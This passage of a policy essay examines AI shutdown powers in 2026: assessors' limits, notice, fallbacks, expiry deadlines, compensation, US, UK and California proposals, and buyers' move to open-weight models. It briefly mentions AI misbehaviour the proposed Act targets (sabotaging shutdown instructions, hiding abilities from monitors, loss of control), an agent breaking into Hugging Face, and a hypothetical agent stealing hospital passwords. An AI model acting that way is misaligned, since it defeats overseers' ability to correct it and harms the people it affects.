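A certificate strong enough to justify a shutdown would require more than that. The assessors have no legal authority to order or block anything, and they get access only through agreements with the companies they assess. A foreign buyer also can't check a certificate if the developer has redacted the evidence. When METR estimated in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

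In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed a higher risk. An assessor in that position can report dangerous behaviour it has seen, but can't give much assurance that a model is free of it.

Assessors inside a developer also see the developer's evidence but not the government's. If officials were worried in June that a China-linked group had access to Mythos, METR's staff could not have confirmed that access from Anthropic's offices. Such assessors may be best suited to certifying that a particular fault has been fixed, which would let customers regain service without depending on an official's goodwill. To certify that the trigger for a shutdown had been met, they would need a wider legal mandate, access to classified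 evidence, and some protection against being removed when they annoy the company.

### Limiting the loss and the length

Notice and a guaranteed fallback model protect a buyer regardless of why the main model is shut down, and a fallback also weakens threats, as the acceptance model suggested. A fallback that is already running can take over without delay, but it costs money and must not share the fault that led to the main model's shutdown. The main gap is that the same government order could remove both models, which could have happened in June if Lutnick had included Anthropic's older models.

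A sensible rule would require long notice for ordinary withdrawals and none for emergencies, because a week's notice before shutting down a dangerous model also gives attackers a week to use it. Under this rule, Windsurf, which had less than a week's notice, would have had time to arrange another supply of Claude. Developers would be tempted to call ordinary withdrawals emergencies, which is a reason to combine the rule with certification.

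A deadline would address a different problem, a shutdown that begins for safety but continues as leverage. The order would lapse after a fixed time unless a court renewed it. Officials could still act at once or make threats before the deadline, but they couldn't keep a model shut down indefinitely while they bargained. World trade rules already set a similar limit for food, under which a country may restrict imports on incomplete evidence but must seek the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

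The review should start automatically, because a company may have good reasons not to sue, as Anthropic had in June. If it doesn't sue, its customers would lose the model without a judge reviewing the order. A short deadline does carry a safety risk, because a rushed judge may end a justified shutdown. Anthropic's repairs took more than two weeks, so the government would have needed at least one renewal.

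A shutdown right is easier to abuse if a product shuts down when officials do nothing. In another proposal that Slashdot described, AI chips would stop working or slow down unless a regulator periodically renewed their licences. The regulator could coerce a buyer by not renewing a licence. If shutdowns instead expired unless renewed, officials would have to keep justifying them.

Compensation for wrongful shutdowns would discourage them if whoever orders the shutdown has to pay. In May 2011, officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of E. coli. The source turned out to be sprouts, and the European Union paid vegetable growers more than €200 million for their losses. Hamburg didn't bear the cost, so the money helped the growers but gave local officials little reason to be careful.

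A government that badly wanted a concession might still order a shutdown and pay the compensation. A developer that expects to pay every customer after a false alarm may instead hesitate to shut down in a real emergency, particularly when most of the harm would fall on third parties. Developers that acted on reasonable evidence should therefore not have to pay compensation, and someone independent would have to judge what was reasonable.

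### A switch the buyer holds

In an isolated deployment, the buyer can hold the only switch. This is the closest AI equivalent to a car recall, in which the manufacturer warns owners and repairs the fault for free, but owners keep their cars and decide when to bring them in. The developer's main remaining leverage is its ability to withhold support, which a contract could partly prevent by promising updates for a fixed period.

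A buyer that sees its own copy malfunction can stop it within minutes. The buyer will be slower when the developer discovers the danger elsewhere, because it must first receive the warning and believe it. Many car owners ignore recall notices for months. The contract could require the buyer to switch the model off within a day of a certified warning, but the developer could not enforce this, just as Anthropic could not enforce its limits on the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

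Extending this arrangement to ordinary companies would also increase the risk of theft, because someone could steal the weights from any customer that had a copy, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### What legislators have proposed

The 2026 proposals differ mainly in whether a judge must approve a shutdown beforehand. In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would give ministers a last-resort power over data centres and the AI systems in them. Anthropic's draft bill became public in October, when Politico obtained it, and The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

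| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | When someone else reviews it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US homeland security secretary | That one of four kinds of incident has occurred | Afterwards, if the company asks | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | US government, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before the shutdown | Anthropic is revising it |
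| Sobel's amendment | A British minister | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has compromised important systems and poses a catastrophic risk | Afterwards, in Parliament | The government rejected the idea in September |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers four kinds of incident: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Only the last requires harm, so officials can act before people die. But the definition of loss of control is very broad. It covers any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and models do this fairly often in minor ways.

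Under the bill, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the intelligence director about a shutdown order, but both belong to the same administration. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, said the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to order a shutdown. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but it could apply to a single account, so the secretary would not have to treat all customers alike.

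A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. Disobeying the order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not provide for an expiry date, compensation or an independent finding of danger. It requires an audit after a shutdown, but the auditors would check whether the company had obeyed. It also does not guarantee customers a backup system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the bill worries businesses that need continuous service.

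An opinion piece in CyberScoop compared the proposed switch to the flawed Clipper Chip of 1993 but conceded that the analogy has limits. The comparison is weak for hosted models because developers already have the controls, and the bill would let officials send an order to the developer without giving officials direct control.

Incidents during structured testing don't count under Lieu and Moran's bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that they introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began in a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The bill probably wouldn't have covered the June jailbreak either, since Amazon's researchers found it by testing Fable 5.

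Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The bill would add a framework for one new power without limiting the existing ones. An official who could not meet its conditions could still pressure a company by sending it a letter under export control law.

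Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Under the Act, the secretary would decide. The other two objections still apply, because the secretary could order anything from the suspension of one account to a full shutdown, and could do so after almost any unintended behaviour.

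The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected chair of their caucus on 18 November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't pass by then, Lieu will be better placed to promote it in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would strongly protect against pretexts and hasty mistakes. The June order would probably have failed the test, because Amazon had demonstrated a possible route to an attack but nobody had reported an attack under way. The same standard would also rule out a shutdown for a danger that was serious but slow to develop.

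Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high standard, because the government switched off its models. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and they could point out that the draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording on this was imprecise and would be rewritten. A court requirement for the government would not protect customers whom Anthropic itself cut off.

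#### Britain

Sobel's amendment has several features that the American bill lacks. A minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to rehearse emergencies, report on what had gone wrong and take steps to prevent a repetition before reopening. The High Court could cancel an official's action and order compensation, but these remedies appear only in the part about enforcing orders against operators suspected of disobeying. It's less clear what an operator that obeyed a mistaken order could claim, and the amendment offers customers nothing.

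The government rejected a kill switch in September, after peers had also called for one. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) reports the government's argument that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model kept running elsewhere. That argument is fair for a model that attacks from abroad, but less persuasive for a faulty model in a British hospital, where stopping it would immediately make the hospital safer.

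Ministers have since moved towards inspection. On 12 October the Cabinet Office promised, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to look at how companies report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to prepare for emergencies involving autonomous agents. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new government clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

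#### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to consider how a shutdown would affect critical infrastructure. Developers would have controlled the switch themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A narrower law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, but it does not let any official order a shutdown.

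Congress may override parts of such laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of the bill's sponsors published a summary in November of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, but the revised text had not yet appeared.

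### One emergency under two designs

Suppose a developer's monitors raise an alert at 6 pm on a Friday. A hosted AI agent seems to be collecting passwords from hospital networks, and it is entering the networks of 20 more hospitals every hour. By 6.30 the developer's engineers have confirmed the activity, but they believe a security company is using the agent to test the hospitals' defences. Officials think the engineers are wrong, but the developer refuses to shut the model down.

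Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary could treat this as a loss of control. If the consultations took three hours, the order would go out at 9.30 pm, by which time the agent would have entered 70 hospitals. Under a rule like Anthropic's, government lawyers would have to gather evidence and find a judge. Even if they moved quickly and obtained an order by noon on Saturday, the agent would have entered 360 hospitals by then.

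If the engineers are right, the judge would probably refuse the shutdown and no customer would lose anything. Under the Act, customers would lose the model on Friday night. Even if the developer appealed at once, the secretary could take five days to restore it or fail to reply.

The better design depends on how likely the danger is to be real. Suppose a real attack does $2 million more harm each hour than a shutdown would, and a needless shutdown costs customers $10 million a day. Acting 14.5 hours sooner saves $29 million if the attack is real, and a mistaken five-day shutdown costs $50 million. The secretary should act without a judge only if the chance of a real attack is above about 63 per cent (50 ÷ 79).

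A short deadline lets an official justify a shutdown on much weaker evidence. If the order lapsed after three days unless a judge renewed it, a mistaken shutdown would cost $30 million, and the secretary would need to be only about 51 per cent sure. With a one-day limit, the figure falls to about 26 per cent. The calculation assumes that the judge rules correctly, but a frightened judge with a day to study an unfamiliar system may not. It also assumes that the harm grows steadily, but an agent that learns as it goes might do most of its damage in the first few hours, which would favour acting sooner.

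All of this assumes the developer obeys the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), found that if the developer refused, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the power quickly, and their realistic option would be to go to court.

A one-day limit would give officials little time to use a shutdown as leverage, but only if they couldn't order it under a different law. The secretary in this example might face a judge on Saturday, but the commerce secretary could stop the same model with an export control letter that had no end date. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the same conditions to any order that takes a deployed model offline, whatever law it is issued under. None of the American proposals is known to do this.

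## Do buyers turn to models that no one can switch off?

Companies have moved much more of their AI work to open-weight models since the US government took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, but the move began months before the shutdown, and buyers who explain it mostly mention price. The comparison with product kill switches predicts such a move for a different reason, which is that buyers who resent a kill switch will look for systems without one. Governments protested loudly but mainly asked for more dependable access to American models.

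### What governments asked for

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI* reports that President Macron warned that European economies and American AI companies would both suffer if the US could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised a similar concern. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

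The main practical idea at the summit was a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt some foreigners from the ban. A source quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) said the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved whole countries, a French hospital could lose access to its model because of a quarrel over tariffs. Approving individual companies might protect the hospital from that, but it would also let officials drop one customer without offending a whole country. The leaders were still discussing the scheme when the summit ended, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

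The European Commission's spokesman challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). Brussels then took its case to the White House rather than to Anthropic, which The Next Web considered the telling detail (*Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). A minister from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that partners should help set such controls rather than have them imposed (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

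In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that his main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, and that he came home without even an informal promise. France had dropped its objections to joining after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Washington was therefore willing to reassure Europe about export controls, but not to limit its own power over American AI.

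Reiners thinks Europeans overestimated the danger of deliberate coercion and that the US should reassure them by guaranteeing access. An informal guarantee would have been easy to give and nearly as easy to break, but European officials could still have cited it when they argued against expensive alternatives.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, argues against those alternatives in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national AI model. They would all build copies of something that already exists, for markets too small to support even one of them, and the copies would be out of date by the time they were finished. He wants countries to specialise instead and trade with partners they trust. His example is 5G, for which the United States had no national equipment maker. American companies bought equipment from allies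 and concentrated on the software and services that run over the networks.

This is a good argument against forty national models, but Helberg does not say what a country should do if its trusted partner stops supplying it. His own example raises this problem, because the United States could rely on foreign 5G equipment partly because it had several suppliers in friendly countries and had shut out Huawei, the supplier it feared.

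### What governments bought

It is hard to trace any government purchase to the shutdown. The EU's best-known response, a package of laws and spending plans to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, came out on 3 June, nine days before Washington's order. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and hopes for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but has not confirmed who will pay. Nolan (2026) explains in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, while the rest would stay open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Bertuzzi found European governments still divided over how far to go and how much to spend.

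France's domestic intelligence agency has decided to replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier, ChapsVision. The French prime minister defended the decision as a way to avoid depending on foreign powers. But the agency had wanted a French replacement for years, and the contract is for data-analysis software, not a frontier AI model.

Some suppliers announced new models within days of the shutdown. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a new model as free of export-control risk. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to American policy. That is plausible for Sakana's advertising, but training a large model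 takes longer than a day or two, so work on the other two models had probably begun before the shutdown. The paper also mentions that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have based national models on Qwen, but both chose it in 2025, before the shutdown.

One of the clearest European acquisitions since June was an American model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The EU had been seeking access to Mythos to study its risks, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's first selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The EU wanted the strongest model even though Washington had just withdrawn it.

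### What open weights protect against

A buyer who downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer or its government later decides. A downloaded Chinese model is therefore much safer from a cut-off than one hosted in China. The buyer still has to worry about flaws or limits from the model's training, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

Many buyers never download the model. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many American start-ups pay a hosting company to run Chinese models for them, partly to keep their data in the United States. The hosting company can cut them off, and the US government can order it to. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said the government could sanction foreign models whose developers stole American technology, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60%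 of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. A start-up that was cut off could still move to another host, or download the weights and run the model itself where the law allowed. A customer of a hosted Claude model has neither option if Anthropic withdraws it.

Running a model also takes chips or rented computing power. Nolan reports that the EU gets about 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. Anthropic can't cut off a German company that runs a Chinese model on an American cloud, but the US government may be able to. The company would also depend on the Chinese developer for the next version.

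### How far has use shifted?

Companies buy AI by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Several firms that handle this traffic publish the share that goes to open-weight models. Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many models, publishes an *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives later Vercel figures. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports results from the data company Databricks. Those results draw on traffic from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

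Two other measures come from buyers. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes a September survey of 400 American business decision-makers commissioned by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Fortune (2026) reports that Ramp, a payments company, counts businesses that pay for platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models.

| Figures from | What they measure | Earlier | Later |
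|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel (Vercel, Constellation Research) | Open-weight share of tokens | 11% in April, 29% in June | 62% on 22 August, a record |
| Databricks (Blake) | Open-weight share of business tokens | 7.3% in July | 30.9% in November |
| Menlo Ventures (观察者网) | Open-weight share of American companies' tokens | 11% in 2025 | 19% in 2026 |
| Ramp (Fortune) | Share of AI-buying businesses that pay for such platforms | 4.5% in January | 6.1% in July |

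Every measure rose, but the levels depend heavily on whose traffic is counted and how. The open-weight share is also much smaller when measured by spending instead of tokens. In Menlo's figures, open-weight models cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens and closed models 70 cents. At those prices, a 19 per cent share of tokens would be about 4 per cent of spending (0.19 × 0.13 = 0.025, against 0.81 × 0.70 = 0.567 for closed models). Chinese models accounted for 89 per cent of what American companies spent on open-weight models.

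### Did the shutdown cause the shift?

Open-weight models were already gaining share quickly before the shutdown on 12 June. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models had taken more than 30 per cent of the traffic every week since early February, up from an average of 11 per cent in 2025 (The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*). The investor Tunguz found that open-weight models from all countries processed 69 per cent of the tokens he could classify on 2 June.

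Vercel's customers didn't rush to open-weight models while Fable 5 was offline either. On 24 June, twelve days after the order, open-weight models accounted for 28.4 per cent of their tokens, close to the month's average. The large rise came in July and August. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, and Tunguz notes that such launches regularly bring a surge of use as developers try the new model.

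The timing doesn't rule out a delayed reaction, because a company that decided in June to reduce its dependence on American models might have needed until the autumn, when Databricks recorded its increase. But the companies that explain their decisions mostly cite cost. The American telecom company AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 per cent within a year. It processes 45 billion tokens a day, so a small difference in price matters a great deal (机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家*, 2026, relaying the Financial Times). Tinder, the dating app, began sending some work to open models after its expected annual AI bill rose from $1 million to $10 million in six months.

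Some buyers do mention control. Menlo's report lists less dependence on the leading developers among the attractions of open weights. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), an executive at the software company SmartBear said he wanted to avoid the risk of an AI developer launching a competing product. This distrust of a supplier has more in common with Windsurf's dispute with Anthropic than with European fears about Washington.

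In a September survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, 27 per cent of the companies that answered could not confidently say which of their models were open-weight (*VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, 2026). If buyers chose open-weight models mainly because they feared a cut-off, they should at least know which of their models are safe from one.

Most of these figures also cover the wrong buyers for this question. Menlo and Ramp measured American companies, which lost Fable 5 in June but had less reason than foreign companies to fear an order based on nationality. A better test would compare how quickly similar European and American companies moved to models that no one can switch off, before and after 12 June. If the Europeans moved noticeably faster, the price of Chinese models could not easily explain the difference, because both groups can buy them.

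### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's sales do not show whether the shutdown drove buyers to models that no one can switch off. According to the company's securities filing of 2 November, revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about 47 per cent more than in the second, when it had grown by about 144 per cent. Someone could argue from the growth that customers forgave the shutdown, or from the slowdown that they did not.

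The dates weaken both arguments. The order lasted from 12 to 30 June, so the shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when growth was faster. Anthropic may have lost sales during those weeks, which would have lowered second-quarter revenue and made third-quarter growth look better. It may also have lost customers afterwards, which would have made third-quarter growth look worse.

Fable 5's return on 1 July probably helped sales in the third quarter, as any strong new model would. Growth could also have slowed because customers moved routine work to cheaper models, because rivals released better products, or because a company with nearly $12 billion in quarterly revenue finds it harder to more than double again. Total revenue reflects new customers, heavier use by existing ones and the loss of others. Separating the effect of the shutdown from the rest would require figures on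 who left, when and why.

### What holds buyers back

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones on average scores. The open-weight Kimi K3 scores 57 on a widely used index of AI capability, against 61 for Claude Opus 5, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University told Nolan that racing to close a gap of a few percentage points might not be worth the cost to Europe.

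The gap can be larger than average on the hardest tasks, however. Tinder's technology chief thought frontier models were already capable enough for about 90 per cent of the company's work, which suggests that cheaper models may soon handle most of it too. A bank searching its own software for weaknesses, by contrast, is the kind of defender that Christakis thought would be less safe without the strongest models. Attackers can download the same open-weight models as the bank, so if it uses only those, it loses the advantage that early access to a stronger model would give it.

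Switching models also takes work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Almost half said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the previous year. Of these, 70 per cent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36 per cent needed more than a month, and only 13 per cent found the change almost effortless. Companies that expected a difficult switch may not have tried, so these figures may understate the work involved.

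For many customers, replacing Fable 5 in June would have taken longer than waiting for it to return. That was luck, because nobody outside the government knew how long the order would last. A six-month shutdown would be a much better test of whether buyers will wait.

### Leaving or hedging

A buyer can leave a hosted model by no longer using it at all, or hedge by keeping it and adding another that can take over. Lindy, an American start-up, left Claude by moving all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the change saved millions of dollars.

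Lindy does not seem to be typical. In Menlo's survey, the share of business AI spending that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50 to 69 per cent in a year, even though open-weight models were processing more tokens. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in this result, but other sources also found that companies were more often adding models than abandoning the leading ones. Le Monde Informatique reports that Databricks' customers were spreading their work over more suppliers. In August Kulp found open-weight models "far from the norm" in business, although they were more popular in highly regulated industries and many companies were testing them.

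Using several models doesn't automatically protect a company from a shutdown, because companies often give them different jobs. A company that sends its simple requests to Kimi and its hardest ones to Fable 5 can fall back on Kimi only if it has tested Kimi on the hard requests and kept the prompts and software ready. McEachran advised organisations in October to plan for a shutdown, and it would be sensible to include such a test in the plan.

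A developer becomes less able to correct its models when a customer leaves, because it can no longer stop what that customer runs. The developer keeps this power over a customer who stays and hedges with a fallback, and that customer has less to lose if the developer uses it. In the acceptance model, a fallback could lead a buyer to accept a switch it would otherwise refuse, so the spread of good open-weight models could make some buyers more willing to accept a developer's switch.

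### Is the market moving towards systems nobody can correct?

Open-weight models pose a safety risk because nobody can recall a flawed copy. If researchers discovered that a popular one could be made to break into hospital networks, hosting companies could switch their customers to a repaired version, but criminals would keep the old one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned after the June shutdown that many Chinese systems had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and would probably match its abilities within months.

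A hospital that moves to such a model adds little to this danger, because criminals can download the weights whether or not the hospital does. The hospital mainly takes on the job of fixing its own copy. Buyers' choices have a larger effect on developers. If enough money goes to companies that publish weights, those companies can train stronger models, and other developers may publish theirs too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes American companies already doing this. In July Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, released an open-weight model, and Nvidia was expanding its own range. Both were competing with cheap Chinese models that customers could adapt, and there is no sign that they were responding to the shutdown.

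Reiners points out that in 2025 the American government relaxed controls on sales of Nvidia's chips to China on the grounds that the controls would only help its rival Huawei. Cutting off access to AI models could also push buyers towards rivals, particularly governments and regulated companies, which have more reason to plan for a cut-off and may take years to change suppliers.

The evidence so far supports only part of the argument from analogy. Companies are running more of their work on models that no developer can recall, but resistance to kill switches seems to be a minor reason. If price is the main reason, better rules on shutdowns would do little to reverse the trend. Closed models would still cost more than five times as much per token as open ones, even if developers could guarantee that they would never use a shutdown as leverage.
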